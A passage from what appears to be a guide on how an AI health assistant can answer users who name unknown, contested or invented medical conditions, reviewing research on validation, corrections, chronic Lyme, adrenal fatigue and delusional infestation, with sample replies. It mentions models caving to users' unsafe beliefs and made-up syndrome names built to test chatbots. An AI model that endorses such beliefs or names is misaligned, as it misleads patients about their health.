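- **A pharmacist**, if nobody has taken the drug yet and the question is what it is or whether it mixes with another.
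- **The prescriber**, if the user wants to start, stop or change a treatment and there is no emergency.

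## What clinical studies show about validation and dismissal

Telling a user to call a doctor or pharmacist helps only if the user does it, and some people who feel disbelieved stop asking for help. Doctors have long had this problem with patients whose pain or diagnosis they doubt. Research on those patients gives some idea of how validation and dismissal affect people. It is only indirect evidence about unverified names, because it mostly concerns illnesses that medicine recognises in some form and replies from a person rather than an AI.

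### Where the idea comes from

The concept of validation comes from psychotherapy. The American psychologist Carl Rogers held that clients change only if the therapist shows them "unconditional positive regard", or caring acceptance without judgment. Marsha Linehan, who treated people diagnosed with borderline personality disorder, compared her idea of validation to this. Meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) find a moderately strong association between a therapist's empathy and the outcome of therapy, according to *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research*. Some of that association could arise because clients who are getting better find their therapists more empathic.

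Nicola, Correia and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to chronic pain in *Defining pain-validation*. They define validation as believing that the pain is real for the person, regarding the way the person expresses it as acceptable, and communicating both. They add that a doctor can do this regardless of any decision about medication or fitness for work.

Linehan described six levels of validation. The table applies them to the example of the user with seizures whose clinic mentioned Jordan syndrome, a name the assistant does not recognise.

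| Level | What an assistant could write | Does it endorse the name? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay attention | "You said the seizures began when you were little. Have they changed recently?" | No |
| 2. Reflect what the person said | "You've had seizures and bad balance for years, and you want to know what treatment there is." | No |
| 3. Put into words what they left unsaid | "I wonder if it's frustrating to have a name and still no plan." | No, but the guess may be wrong |
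| 4. Explain the reaction by the person's history or biology | "After so many years of this, it makes sense that you want an answer." | Only if the explanation is the named condition |
| 5. Show that the reaction is reasonable now | "Most people would want to ask about treatment after an appointment like that." | No |
| 6. Treat the person as a capable equal | "I don't recognise this name, and I'd rather tell you than guess." | No |

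The fourth level is the easiest to get wrong. "Of course you're exhausted, Jordan syndrome does that to people" is kind, but it treats the condition as established and makes a medical claim about it. The fifth level applies only to reactions that are reasonable. An assistant can tell a user that wanting relief is reasonable without saying that doubling the dose is reasonable too. At the sixth level, an assistant can be frank, but it would be lying if it wrote "I've been through this myself".

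### Experiments on people in pain

In *The effect of validating and invalidating communication on satisfaction, pain and affect*, researchers randomly assigned 28 nurses with back pain to a validating or an invalidating interview. The validated nurses were more satisfied with the interview. Their negative feelings, pain ratings and frustration fell, while the other group's frustration rose.

In a Swedish experiment on memory, fifty volunteers, nearly all students, held up a bucket of sand with a straight arm for as long as they could while a distressing sound played. They did this four times. After each attempt they heard a list of ten words, then talked with the experimenter for about three minutes. The experimenter told half the volunteers that their reactions were common and understandable, but treated the other half's reactions as odd and implied that other people had coped differently.

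About seven minutes after the last list, the volunteers took a surprise test of how many of the 40 words they could recall. The validated group recalled 8.6 words on average and the invalidated group 6.2. The validated group also wrongly recalled fewer words that were not on the lists, 0.6 against 1.9. The reported effect sizes are 0.99 for correct words and 1.62 for wrong ones (Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, where 0.8 counts as large). The raw averages and spreads give about 0.9 and 1.1, so the second figure may partly reflect statistical adjustment.

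If this carries over to medical advice, a user who feels dismissed may remember less of the safety information that follows. That is very uncertain, because recalling a word list is not much like recalling when to call an ambulance. The experiment also did not replicate the nurses' improvement in pain and mood. Both groups of volunteers reported similar increases in pain over successive attempts, and validation made no significant difference to their positive or negative feelings. However, validated volunteers came to dwell on the pain somewhat less, while the others came to dwell on it more.

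Another small Swedish study tested whether people can learn to validate. The partners or close relatives of 20 people with chronic pain had about 45 minutes of training. Trained raters scored their conversations from 1 to 7 without knowing which came before the training. The average score for validation rose from 2.5 to 3.9 (*d* = 0.97), and the average score for invalidation fell from 3.4 to 2.5 (*d* = 0.59).

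The benefit to the people in pain was much smaller. Their negative feelings fell from 15.8 to 14.1 on a scale from 10 to 50 (*d* = 0.32), which was significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test. Their pain rose slightly and their positive feelings fell slightly, but neither change was significant. The study had no untrained group, so a second conversation might have gone a little better even without training. In a similar study, 18 physiotherapists also validated patients more after training, and their interviews became longer.

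### Does validation help, or does invalidation hurt?

The experiments with nurses and students compared a validating reply with an openly invalidating one. Neither included a neutral, businesslike reply, so they can't show how much of the difference came from validation and how much from invalidation. An experiment that Nicola and colleagues summarise has the same limitation. In it, people who received invalidating responses during a stressful task had higher heart rates and more negative emotion than those who received validating ones.

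A little evidence suggests that criticism matters more than validation. An abstract in Physician's Weekly reports that criticism from others helped explain how much chronic pain limited people's daily lives, while validation did not. If that is right, removing a dismissive sentence from an assistant's reply would help more than adding a sympathetic one. But the finding is a correlation, and people who cope badly may attract more criticism.

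Very brief invalidation may do little harm. In *The who and what of validation*, participants imagined something upsetting and then received ten seconds of invalidating feedback. Their heart rates fell and their positive emotions rose. The researchers suggest that the feedback may have been a slight relief after the upsetting images, or just interesting. They also note that earlier experiments repeated the feedback for around 30 minutes. One cold sentence from an assistant is closer to the ten-second feedback, but a user who keeps returning to the same conversation may experience something more like the repeated feedback.

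Validation from a partner doesn't always go with better outcomes either. The systematic review *Empathy and validation in chronic pain couples* found mostly favourable associations, including better physical functioning and happier relationships. But in one of the studies it covers, when the man was the patient, more validation from his spouse went with greater pain and lower marital satisfaction. Perhaps spouses offer more sympathy when the pain is worse.

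People also differ in which responses they perceive as invalidating. In *Interpretations of partners' responses to pain behaviours*, patients and their partners gave their views on a set of possible responses to someone in pain. Patients often perceived problem-solving as invalidating, but partners rarely did. A few patients also perceived an offer of help as invalidating because it seemed to imply that they were weak. Encouraging the person to talk about the pain was the only response that nobody perceived as invalidating.

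This is a problem for AI assistants, which usually answer a health question with a list of things to try. A young adviser quoted in *Communication in youth mental health clinical encounters* complained that crisis service staff went straight to solutions, which implied that the feelings were a problem. An assistant shouldn't delay emergency advice to express sympathy first. When nothing is urgent, though, a sentence reflecting what the user said adds little length, and a question may be better received than another suggestion.

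### The number needed to offend

While the experiments above varied the tone of the reply, Jon Stone and colleagues varied the name of the illness in a study published in the BMJ in 2002. They asked neurology outpatients in Edinburgh to imagine that they had a weak leg, that their tests were normal, and that a doctor gave the problem a particular label. The patients were then asked whether the doctor would be suggesting that they were putting it on, that they were mad, or that they were imagining their symptoms. Stone and colleagues counted a label as offensive to anyone who answered yes to at least one of these.

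The *number needed to offend* is the number of patients who would have to hear a label before one took offence. It is 1 divided by the share of patients offended, so a label that offends a third of patients scores 3. A higher score is better because it means the label offends fewer patients.

| Label | Number needed to offend |
|---|---|
| Hysterical weakness | 2 |
| Medically unexplained weakness | 3 |
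| Stress-related weakness | 6 |
| Functional weakness | 9 |
| Multiple sclerosis | 43 |

Surprisingly, "medically unexplained" did almost as badly as "hysterical", even though doctors had adopted it partly because it seemed neutral, and it was literally true in the imagined case. Patients presumably took it to mean that there was nothing to explain. An assistant that writes "I can't verify that this condition exists" may run into the same problem, even though the sentence is accurate. "Functional" did better. It means that the nervous system is not working properly although nothing in it is visibly damaged, so patients who hear it at least learn that something is wrong.

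The patients were imagining being given a diagnosis, and their views are more than twenty years old. "Functional" may have gained other associations since. The score also measures only offence. Multiple sclerosis scored best in the table, but a doctor who used that label for a patient with normal tests would probably be giving a false diagnosis. The study therefore supports choosing words carefully when a name is in doubt, but it doesn't justify picking the label the user would like best.

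### What patients say about being disbelieved

Interviews and online posts describe dismissal more fully than the experiments do, but they come from people who chose to take part or post, often through patient groups. Someone whose doctor believed them at once has less reason to volunteer, so these accounts can show what dismissal is like and what patients think it led to, but not how often it happens.

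Lyme disease is a bacterial infection spread by ticks, and some people have fatigue, pain or trouble concentrating long after treatment. For *Promoting a Positive Relationship Between Physicians and Patients with Lyme Disease*, Hickman, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 American parents who had a Lyme-related diagnosis during pregnancy. They recruited the parents through doctors, Lyme advocates and online interest groups. All 27 said a health professional had dismissed them at some point, and over two thirds had felt they were not believed. One doctor told a patient that Lyme was no big deal compared with cancer.

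Seventy percent of these patients mentioned openness as important, including openness about what the doctor did not know. One parent would much rather have heard that the doctor was unsure and was referring them to somebody else. Another was moved almost to tears because a doctor had asked what they thought was going on.

However, admitting ignorance was not enough by itself. One parent complained about a private practitioner who had encouraged the family to seek treatment and then turned out not to know what to do. *Ten years on* (Haskell, Giardina and colleagues, 2025), a review of patients' part in diagnosis, similarly concludes that many patients prefer honesty to certainty, as long as there is a plan. An assistant that says it doesn't recognise a name should therefore also offer a next step.

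Ehlers-Danlos syndromes are inherited disorders of connective tissue that often cause chronic pain. Doyle, Vershaw and colleagues

*Painful subjects* (2026) reports interviews with 39 people with these diagnoses, recruited through specialist clinicians and two patient organisations. About half described clinicians who had doubted their pain. Many responded by going quiet, agreeing that everything was fine or playing the pain down so that nobody would accuse them of exaggerating. The pain then went untreated until some of them could not bear it. One person who could not get out of bed still waited about 48 hours before going to an emergency department.

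By contrast, the few who had met a clinician who believed them said they doubted themselves less and spoke more openly about their pain. This matters for an assistant's triage questions, because a user who expects disbelief may understate the symptoms that would change the advice.

Sargeant and colleagues analysed 305 posts about long COVID from Reddit and a Mayo Clinic forum. They picked discussion threads to fit themes such as stigma and challenging medicine, and one thread was about how to deal with dismissive doctors, so complaints were bound to be common. They also cite a review of research on 13 contested or hard-to-diagnose illnesses. In that review, the effects of invalidation ranged from mild self-doubt to suicidal thoughts, and included losing trust in clinicians and avoiding healthcare altogether.

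Some patients blame a missed diagnosis on not being believed. *Recommendations From the Twitter Hashtag #DoctorsAreDickheads* (Sharma, Mann and colleagues, 2020) examines 491 tweets, about half of them from patients or patient advocates. The sample was highly self-selected, but Haskell and colleagues also cite research in which patients who perceived dismissal or disrespect were more likely to report errors, especially diagnostic ones. Doctors who don't listen may miss things, but patients may also remember a doctor as dismissive because the diagnosis turned out to be wrong.

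### Harms of confirming the wrong label

A wrong label also does harm, so clinicians can't solve these problems by agreeing with whatever the patient believes. One of the tweets came from someone whose doctors had attributed leg pain to fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, and said they could do nothing. The person had blood clots, which later spread to the lungs. Fibromyalgia is real, and the patient may well have had it, but the doctors looked no further because of the label. An assistant that accepts a name and attributes every new symptom to it could make the same mistake.

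Needless treatment is another risk. Hickman and colleagues describe two accounts of lasting illness after Lyme disease. Post-treatment Lyme disease syndrome requires a documented infection and symptoms that persist for at least six months after antibiotics, and current evidence points to a continuing immune reaction. "Chronic Lyme disease" is a broader term that suggests a continuing infection. The fatigue can be just as real in either case, but only a continuing infection gives an obvious reason for more antibiotics. An assistant that confirms "chronic Lyme" to be kind may also seem to endorse more antibiotics, which have side effects and may have no infection left to treat.

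A diagnosis can also become part of how people see themselves. Neumann, Steiner-Hofbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing self- and desired psychiatric diagnoses among emerging adults*, surveyed 93 Austrian clinical psychologists about patients who arrive with a diagnosis in mind. Nearly three quarters said they saw self-diagnosed patients more often than before, and that the diagnosis was usually attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or autism. The psychologists thought these patients mainly wanted relief from guilt, a sense of identity or recognition from others, and less often access to treatment.

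Psychologists said some patients cried, threatened to sue, or refused to pay when the assessment did not support the diagnosis they expected, and some went from one assessor to the next until somebody agreed. One patient accepted that she did not meet the criteria for ADHD but asked for the diagnosis anyway. Another, diagnosed with bipolar disorder, rejected the finding because "the AI says something different".

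That last case is a single anecdote, and it doesn't show what the AI was told or whether it was wrong. The survey as a whole also calls for caution. Neumann and colleagues emailed about 5,500 psychologists and fewer than 2% took part, although many of the others would not have done enough assessments to qualify. Psychologists with a difficult patient to describe may have been more likely to respond. Nobody asked the patients, some of whom may have been right. The survey shows much the same kind of disagreement as the interviews about Ehlers-Danlos syndromes, but from the clinician's perspective, and neither study establishes who was correct in any given case.

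The psychologists also described what made an unwelcome result easier to accept. One said that patients usually took it well after an empathetic explanation of what ADHD and autism are, why the expected diagnosis did not fit, how the psychologist reached a different one, and what treatment was available. A patient who had hoped for ADHD and cried on receiving a third diagnosis of personality disorder eventually came to terms with it. The psychologists kept their conclusion and changed how they explained it. Correcting a false belief about whether a disease exists is a different skill.

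### How far the findings apply to software

An AI assistant lacks much of what made those explanations work. The psychologist had interviewed and tested the patient and could offer another diagnosis in place of the rejected one. An assistant has only a few paragraphs of text. It can say that a name is unfamiliar or that the symptoms don't match the published description, but it usually can't offer a firm alternative. It should therefore be slower than a clinician to tell a user that a diagnosis is right or wrong.

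A doctor's belief can also lead to a referral, a prescription or a sick note, and part of the relief that patients describe may come from these. An assistant cannot provide any of them, but it cannot refuse them either, so a user may have less reason to hide or exaggerate symptoms.

Validation doesn't seem to require seeing or hearing the other person. In *Rapport Building in Written Crisis Services*, counsellors who worked only in writing used it 647 times across 226 conversations, more than any other active listening technique. This shows that trained counsellors consider it workable in text, but not that it helped. *Effects of (in)validation and plain versus technical language* (2019) studied validation and pain in 132 pain-free volunteers using a computer-controlled simulation, which is even further from ordinary conversation.

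John Ayers and colleagues (2023) had health professionals compare doctors' and ChatGPT's replies to 195 medical questions from a public Reddit forum. The raters judged 45% of ChatGPT's replies empathetic or very empathetic, compared with fewer than 5% of the doctors'. But ChatGPT's replies were about four times as long, the doctors were answering unpaid in their spare time, and the patients themselves did not rate the replies.

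Yidan Yin and colleagues (2024) asked people who had described a difficult situation how heard they felt after reading a reply. They felt more heard when AI had written the reply than when a person had, but less heard if they were told it came from AI. Users of an assistant always know that its replies come from AI, so they may still feel heard, but the effect is probably weaker than blind comparisons suggest.

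Neither study involved a doubtful diagnosis, so neither shows whether a model can validate a user's experience without endorsing the diagnosis the user names. The experiments on pressure described earlier give reason to worry, since many models came to agree with an unsafe belief after a user repeated it or appealed to past experience. A clinician who validates too freely affects one patient at a time and may see that patient again, whereas an assistant gives similar replies to a very large number of people, some of whom will take them to their next appointment as evidence.

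## How to say that a name is doubtful, contested or false

An assistant that responds kindly to a user's symptoms may still have to address the name. It can cast doubt on the name by saying "I don't know this name" or "somebody made this up", but the second claim needs far more evidence.

### Five statements and the evidence for each

| Statement | What the assistant needs before making it | Example |
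|---|---|---|
| "I don't know this name." | Only its own failure to place the name | Jordan syndrome, for a model that has no record of it |
| "I searched for it and found nothing." | A search it really ran, and a note of where it looked and which spellings it tried | "Síndrome de Jordan" in a list of synonyms |
| "Medical bodies do not accept this diagnosis." | A dated statement about this diagnosis from a named body | Adrenal fatigue |
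| "Experts disagree about it." | A source for each side, and the exact point in dispute | Chronic Lyme disease |
| "Somebody invented it." | The inventor's own account, or an investigation that traced the name | Bixonimania |

"Recognise" can mean "know of" or "accept", so a user who reads "I don't recognise this condition" may think the assistant is rejecting the diagnosis when it only means that it doesn't know the name. "I don't know this name" avoids this ambiguity.

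Most medical bodies have never issued a statement about most names, so an assistant that finds no statement should say that it found none, not that the name was rejected. A rejected name isn't necessarily a hoax, since doctors and alternative practitioners have coined many such names for patients who really were ill.

### What research on corrections finds

Corrections usually weaken a false belief without removing it. The backfire effect that writers of health advice often fear, where a correction makes people hold the belief more firmly, is fairly rare, according to a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025).

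Estimates of how much corrections weaken belief in false claims vary a lot. Nathan Walter and colleagues (2021) pooled 24 studies of corrections to health misinformation on social media and found an average effect of *d* = 0.40, which is small to medium. Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín (2023) pooled a wider range of studies on scientific claims and found an average of 0.19, with so much uncertainty that the true effect could be zero. Chan and colleagues (2017) found effects above 1 in an earlier analysis, but it covered laboratory experiments in which people had often met the false claim only minutes before. A user who has explained their illness by one name for years is likely to be harder to persuade.

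Corrections work best when they give a detailed reason, and it also helps to say what is true instead. *Debunking health myths on the internet* explains that people use health information to build a simple causal story about what they observe, that a bare correction leaves a gap in that story, and that many people prefer a complete but wrong story to an incomplete one. Dolan (2026) reports in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* that fact-checking and alternative explanations slightly weaken even conspiracy beliefs. An assistant usually can't supply the right diagnosis, but it can name other possible causes and the tests that would find them.

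Repeating a false claim makes people more likely to believe it, even when they know better, and the first few repetitions have the largest effect. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore advise communicators to state the falsehood briefly and give the correction more prominence. An assistant has to use the user's name for the condition at least once to make clear what it is discussing. This probably does little harm, because the user already knows the name. It would be worse to write a paragraph on the supposed symptoms of bixonimania, followed by a line saying it is fake.

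The effect of a correction also fades as people forget it. In *One Dose Is Not Enough*, Craig and Vijaykumar (2023) found that the World Health Organization's myth-busting graphics about COVID-19 made people rate false statements as less truthful, but some of the benefit disappeared when people saw misinformation afterwards. The same could happen to a user who reads a careful reply and then goes back to the website that sells the cure.

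Most of this research concerns general claims, such as whether a vaccine is safe, rather than people's beliefs about their own bodies. Still, one encouraging finding for software is that corrections appearing to come from an algorithm worked as well as those from another user.

### Adrenal fatigue, a rejected label for real symptoms

Adrenal fatigue is a popular explanation for exhaustion, poor sleep and cravings for salt or sugar. The theory is that prolonged stress wears out the adrenal glands, which make the hormone cortisol, until they produce slightly less than the body needs, but not so little that ordinary blood tests can detect the shortfall. The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, tells patients that adrenal fatigue is not a real medical condition and that no scientific facts support the theory. Flávio Cadegiani and Claudio Kater reached the same conclusion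 in a 2016 review of 58 studies.

The Society does not dismiss the symptoms. It warns that people who accept the label may lose time before a doctor finds the real cause, which could be depression, sleep apnoea or *adrenal insufficiency*, a true shortage of adrenal hormones. Blood tests can detect adrenal insufficiency, which can be fatal without treatment.

The two names are easy to confuse, and doing so could cause serious harm. If a user writes "my adrenals don't make enough cortisol, so I take hydrocortisone", they probably have adrenal insufficiency, and an assistant that tells them adrenal fatigue is a myth might lead them to stop a medicine they need to stay alive. Stopping an "adrenal support" supplement can also be risky, because some contain hormones, and a person's own glands may slow down in response and take months to recover. A user who has taken one for a while should speak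 to a doctor before stopping.

### The empathetic refutational interview

A doctor can also try to make a patient more receptive before correcting them. Researchers in JITSUVAX, an EU-funded project, developed the *empathetic refutational interview* to do this with patients who hesitate over vaccines. It assumes that an argument against vaccines often rests on a deeper motive, such as fear, distrust of authority or a religious concern. The doctor tries to answer the argument without attacking the motive.

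Holford (2022), in *Report on Experiments to develop empathetic refutational interview*, sets out four steps. The right-hand column applies them to a diagnosis.

| Step | With a patient who doubts a vaccine | With a user who says they have adrenal fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Elicit concerns | Ask what worries them, and listen for the motive | "What made adrenal fatigue seem to fit?" |
| 2. Affirm | Agree with whatever is true or reasonable in the worry | "Normal test results aren't much comfort when you're still exhausted." |
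| 3. Refute | Explain why the claim is wrong, and offer another explanation | "Stress can wear people out, but studies haven't shown that it does so by running down the adrenal glands. Poor sleep, for example, can cause the same exhaustion." |
| 4. Give facts | Describe the risks of the disease and what vaccination does | "A doctor can test whether your glands make enough cortisol, and check for sleep apnoea." |

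Holford tested the steps online. In one experiment, 1,100 British adults read a forum post against vaccines and a doctor's reply. One post accused the authorities of covering up important information. Half the participants read a reply that said only that the recommended vaccines were safe and effective. For the other half, the doctor agreed that people aren't always told the whole truth, then explained that independent experts had checked the evidence and that anyone could look up reported side effects. This second group found the doctor's reply more compelling by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale and supported it more by 0.7 points. But they did not become more willing to be vaccinated, and their support for the original argument fell no further than in the other group.

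The longer answer in that comparison was both kinder and better explained, so the comparison does not separate the two effects. A later experiment tried to separate them by assigning 700 Americans with neutral or negative views of COVID-19 vaccines to one of four groups: almost no intervention, facts alone, a direct refutation with facts, or the full interview. Willingness to be vaccinated rose in the last three groups, with no significant difference among them. Participants supported the empathetic refutation more than the direct one, but they did not find it significantly more compelling, and it did not produce significantly more trust in the doctor or openness to further information. These trials support giving reasons more strongly than they support affirming the patient first.

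The first step had the weakest results. In an early experiment with 226 unvaccinated people, those who explained how they had reached their position became less confident that they could justify it, but two later experiments did not replicate this. Still, asking did no harm, and a doctor can't affirm a concern without knowing what it is.

Real patients can walk out, unlike paid participants, who read a scenario to the end. Fasce, Mustață and colleagues (2025) tested the method with 30 Romanian general practitioners and 334 patients hesitant about flu or HPV vaccines in *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing*. Some of the doctors trained in the new method, some trained in motivational interviewing (an older method that draws out the patient's own reasons for change and does not use refutation), and the rest had no training.

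Willingness rose by 1.79 points among patients of doctors trained in the empathetic interview, against 0.43 in the untrained group. The trained doctors' patients had started out less willing, which left more room for a rise, but the difference remained significant after adjustment. The difference in attitudes to vaccines was no longer significant after adjustment. Only motivational interviewing significantly increased the number of patients who booked an appointment. One doctor admitted to choosing which patients to talk to, so the results may overstate the method's effect.

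Affirming seems easier to learn than refuting. In *A randomized controlled trial of empathetic refutational learning*, 167 British and Finnish health professionals received written examples of the interview and 180 others received a standard approach based on facts. The first group used more affirmations but corrected misconceptions no more often and found the arguments just as hard to refute. In *Piloting short empathetic refutational interview modules in clinical training* (Holford, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), an hour's training raised health staff's confidence, but so did an ordinary communication class of the same length.

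The doctors in these trials had good evidence that the claim was false. An assistant that merely doesn't know a name has no such evidence. If it worked through the four steps with the parent of a child with Jordan syndrome, it would gently but wrongly deny that the condition exists. An assistant should use the third step only when it can show that a medical body has rejected the diagnosis or that somebody invented it.

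### Chronic Lyme disease, where experts disagree

When an illness is contested, an assistant has to say exactly what the dispute is about. In the case of chronic Lyme disease, doctors agree that patients are ill but disagree about whether living bacteria cause the lasting symptoms and whether more antibiotics help.

A 2020 joint guideline from the Infectious Diseases Society of America and two other American medical societies recommends against further antibiotics for people who still have fatigue, pain or trouble concentrating after standard treatment, unless there is objective evidence of infection. In the largest trial behind this position, Anneleen Berende and colleagues (2016) gave 280 Dutch patients two weeks of intravenous antibiotics, followed by twelve weeks of either more antibiotics or a placebo. The longer treatment did not improve their quality of life.

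The International Lyme and Associated Diseases Society disagrees. In its 2014 guideline, it argues that infection can persist and advises doctors to consider retreatment case by case. Its supporters point to experiments that found signs of surviving bacteria in treated mice and monkeys. They also cite a trial by Lauren Krupp and colleagues (2003), in which fatigue improved in 64% of patients given a month of intravenous antibiotics, compared with 19% of those given a placebo. But the antibiotics did not improve patients' thinking, and four of the 55 participants, three of them on placebo, needed hospital care for complications. Krupp and colleagues concluded that the results did not support further antibiotics.

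The evidence on treatment favours the 2020 guideline. The cause is less settled, because the failure of antibiotics to help doesn't prove that no bacteria remain. An assistant could write: "Doctors agree that people can be ill long after Lyme disease, but disagree about whether the infection is still there. Trials of longer antibiotic treatment have mostly found no lasting benefit, and the treatment harmed some patients." This is more useful than "chronic Lyme is controversial", which might make the user think the case for months of antibiotics is as good as the case against. The assistant should also ask whether a test ever showed Lyme disease, since some people who are said to have chronic Lyme have no evidence of a past infection.

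### Why "not recognised" needs a date

In 1955 an unexplained illness affected nearly 300 staff at the Royal Free Hospital in London. Fifteen years later, two psychiatrists argued in the British Medical Journal that it had been mass hysteria. By then the World Health Organization already listed myalgic encephalomyelitis, a name that came from the outbreak, among diseases of the nervous system. Many doctors continued to doubt the illness, now usually called ME/CFS, for decades. In 2015 the US Institute of Medicine concluded that it is a serious, chronic disease that affects many body systems.

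Advice on treatment changed too. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommended a programme of steadily increasing exercise in 2007 and advised against it in 2021. An assistant that relied on the older guideline could now give harmful advice even if it correctly accepted the illness as real.

An assistant that calls a diagnosis "not recognised" should say which body doesn't recognise it and how recent its information is, as in "the Endocrine Society did not accept this diagnosis when I last had information, in June 2026". Doctors once doubted ME/CFS and later accepted it, but that doesn't make adrenal fatigue any more likely to be real. People remember cases like ME/CFS and mostly forget the doubted illnesses that stayed rejected.

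### Fixed false beliefs about infestation

People with *delusional infestation* are certain that their bodies are infested with insects, worms, fibres or something else, although examinations find no infestation. They feel real itching, crawling or biting, and many bring doctors samples of skin or lint as proof. Ordinary correction is unlikely to change their minds, because a delusion is a belief that persists despite the evidence.

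Doctors first have to check that the belief is false. *British Association of Dermatologists guidelines for the management of adults* (Ahmed, Affleck and colleagues, 2022) tells them to examine the whole body, inspect the samples, and look for other causes, including drug use and physical disease. An assistant can do none of this, and the user may have scabies, so it should not tell anyone that they are deluded. The British Association of Dermatologists' patient leaflet, *Concerns about infestation* (2022), is a good model for wording. It describes what people feel and mentions specks or fibres "that others may be unable to see", without saying whether anything is there.

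*Delusional infestation* (Baptista Gonçalves, Goulding and Mughal) advises family doctors neither to confirm nor to directly confront a patient's belief that they are infested. If doctors find no infestation, they should calmly say so and not prescribe antibiotics or antiparasitic drugs without a clear reason. They can still treat the damaged skin and acknowledge the patient's distress.

How much to tell the patient is disputed. In *Ethical and Communicative Challenges in Informing Patients with Delusional Infestation*, Kemperman, Saradjzada and colleagues (2025) discussed the question with 11 professionals, including dermatologists, psychiatrists and ethicists. Several avoided the word "delusion" because patients who hear it often leave and get no treatment. They preferred sentences such as "We may have different ideas about what's causing this, and that's okay". Some also described the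 problem as the brain focusing too much on certain sensations. One ethical objection is that an inaccurate explanation deprives patients of an informed choice. Kemperman and colleagues answer that autonomy depends on a trusting relationship, and that naming the diagnosis may not always be necessary.

A panel of 34 specialists agreed on 20 of 22 statements about delusional infestation, but not on whether to name the diagnosis explicitly (*Consensus recommendations for the diagnosis and management of delusional infestation*, Kemperman, Vulink and colleagues, 2026). Only 45% were in favour, according to The Medical Republic's *Consensus reached on delusional infestation care (almost)*. The panel strongly agreed that doctors must tell patients when a drug they prescribe is an antipsychotic.

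Unlike a doctor, who can hold back a diagnosis and return to it at the next visit, an assistant has no diagnosis to withhold, and it can answer honestly if the user asks, "Do you believe me?" It could say, "I believe you feel something crawling on your skin. I can't tell from here what is causing it, but the two doctors who examined you found no parasites." It should then suggest a dermatologist, whom many patients with this complaint will see more willingly than a psychiatrist.

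Some users' attempts at treatment are dangerous. People with delusional infestation may cut their skin or put bleach on it, and *Undiagnosed Delusional Infestation Leading to Severe Self-Inflicted Injuries* describes a patient whose life-threatening wounds needed surgery. If a user mentions bleach, pesticide, deep wounds or thoughts of suicide, the assistant should deal with that first and direct them to urgent help. It can say that bleach burns skin whatever is causing the crawling, which does not require the user to give up the belief. If a parent is using bleach or pesticide on a child, the assistant should tell them plainly that they must stop and that a doctor must see the child today, even if the parent takes this as disbelief.

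## How to put the reply together and hold it in later turns

A reply to someone who mentions an unverified name has up to six parts. This table lists them in order, with an example of each for the user whose genetics clinic diagnosed Jordan syndrome. The example assumes the assistant doesn't know the name and has no search tool.

| Part | Why it comes here | In the reply about Jordan syndrome |
|---|---|---|
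| Urgent signs | Everything else can wait | "If a seizure lasts more than five minutes, call an ambulance." |
| Acknowledgement | The user is less likely to read the next part as disbelief | "You've had seizures since you were little, so I can see why you want to know about treatment." |
| What the assistant checked and found | The user learns that the advice below does not assume the name | "I don't know the name Jordan syndrome, and I can't search from here." |
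| Help that doesn't rest on the name | The user gets something useful even if they never reply | "For now, keep taking any seizure medicine you already have, and note when each seizure happens and how long it lasts." |
| One question | Its answer could settle the name | "Does the clinic's letter name the gene?" |
| A way to confirm | The user may not know the answer | "If not, the clinic can tell you the full name and who should decide on treatment." |

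The right-hand column reads from top to bottom as a complete reply of just under 100 words. The order is a judgement based on separate findings about triage, validation and corrections, so a developer would still need to test the full sequence.

Most replies should be shorter than this. In an emergency, the assistant should give the urgent advice and leave out almost everything else. Mount Sinai's researchers say that people with symptoms such as shortness of breath, a severe allergic reaction or a change in mental status should seek care directly rather than rely on a chatbot alone. If nothing in the message suggests danger, a list of warning signs only makes the reply longer and more frightening. A student who asks about a name from a textbook needs no acknowledgement. If a search has already identified the name, the assistant can leave out the question about it and the advice on how to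 confirm it.

The assistant should put its question first when the answer determines how urgent the problem is. For example, it should ask "Are you having trouble breathing now?" before it discusses registries.

### A disease renamed after the cutoff

A user writes, "My doctor says I have PMOS. Does that mean I can't have children?" The assistant's training data ends in January 2026, four months before polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS) was renamed PMOS.

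An assistant that endorses the term might reply, "PMOS, or premenstrual mood-onset syndrome, causes low mood before a period. It doesn't affect fertility." The user does have PMOS, but the assistant has made up a different illness to fit the letters. An assistant that dismisses the term might reply, "There's no condition called PMOS. You probably mean PMS, which is very common and nothing to worry about."

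With a search tool, the assistant can do much better:

> "PMOS is the new name for polycystic ovary syndrome, or PCOS. It can make it harder to get pregnant, but most people who have it can with treatment. The name changed in May 2026, but the treatment is the same, so advice about PCOS still applies to you."

The words "new name for" are the most useful part of this reply, because they let the user find decades of information under the old name. According to MCHRI, the two names will coexist for three years, and the diagnostic criteria stay the same. The reply doesn't need a question or a warning about uncertainty.

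Without a search tool, the assistant could write: "I don't know the name PMOS, which may be newer than my information. Does your doctor's letter give the full name or an older one? I don't want to guess about your fertility before we know which condition this is." Saying that the name may be "newer than my information" attributes the problem to a possible gap in the assistant's knowledge, without suggesting that the user misheard.

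### An invented syndrome with urgent symptoms

Another user writes: "I've had a fever, a stiff neck and a headache since last night. I have Casper-Lew Syndrome. What should I take for it?"

An endorsing reply would say that these are typical symptoms of Casper-Lew Syndrome and recommend rest and ibuprofen. A dismissing reply might be, "Casper-Lew Syndrome isn't real, so there is nothing to take for it. Try not to diagnose yourself online." The second reply is correct about the name but could do as much harm as the first, because neither tells the user to go to hospital.

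> "Please go to an emergency department now, or call an ambulance if you can't get there safely. A fever with a stiff neck and headache can be meningitis, which needs urgent treatment. I don't know Casper-Lew Syndrome, but you need to be seen today whatever the cause."

The important words are "now" and "whatever the cause". The second phrase lets the user act on the advice without first giving up the diagnosis.

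If the user had mentioned only tiredness, the assistant would have time to look up the name. A search could find HealthDay's report, which lists Casper-Lew Syndrome among the terms researchers made up. The assistant could then write, "Researchers invented this name to test chatbots, and I can't find anyone using it for a real illness. Where did you come across it? If a doctor gave it to you, they may have said a similar name, so you could ask them to write it down." The tiredness still needs attention, so the reply should also ask how long it has lasted. The same reply also suits people who send this message to test the assistant.

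### A contested diagnosis from a practitioner

The third user writes: "I've been exhausted for a year. A private clinic says it's chronic Lyme and wants me on antibiotics for six months. Should I start?"

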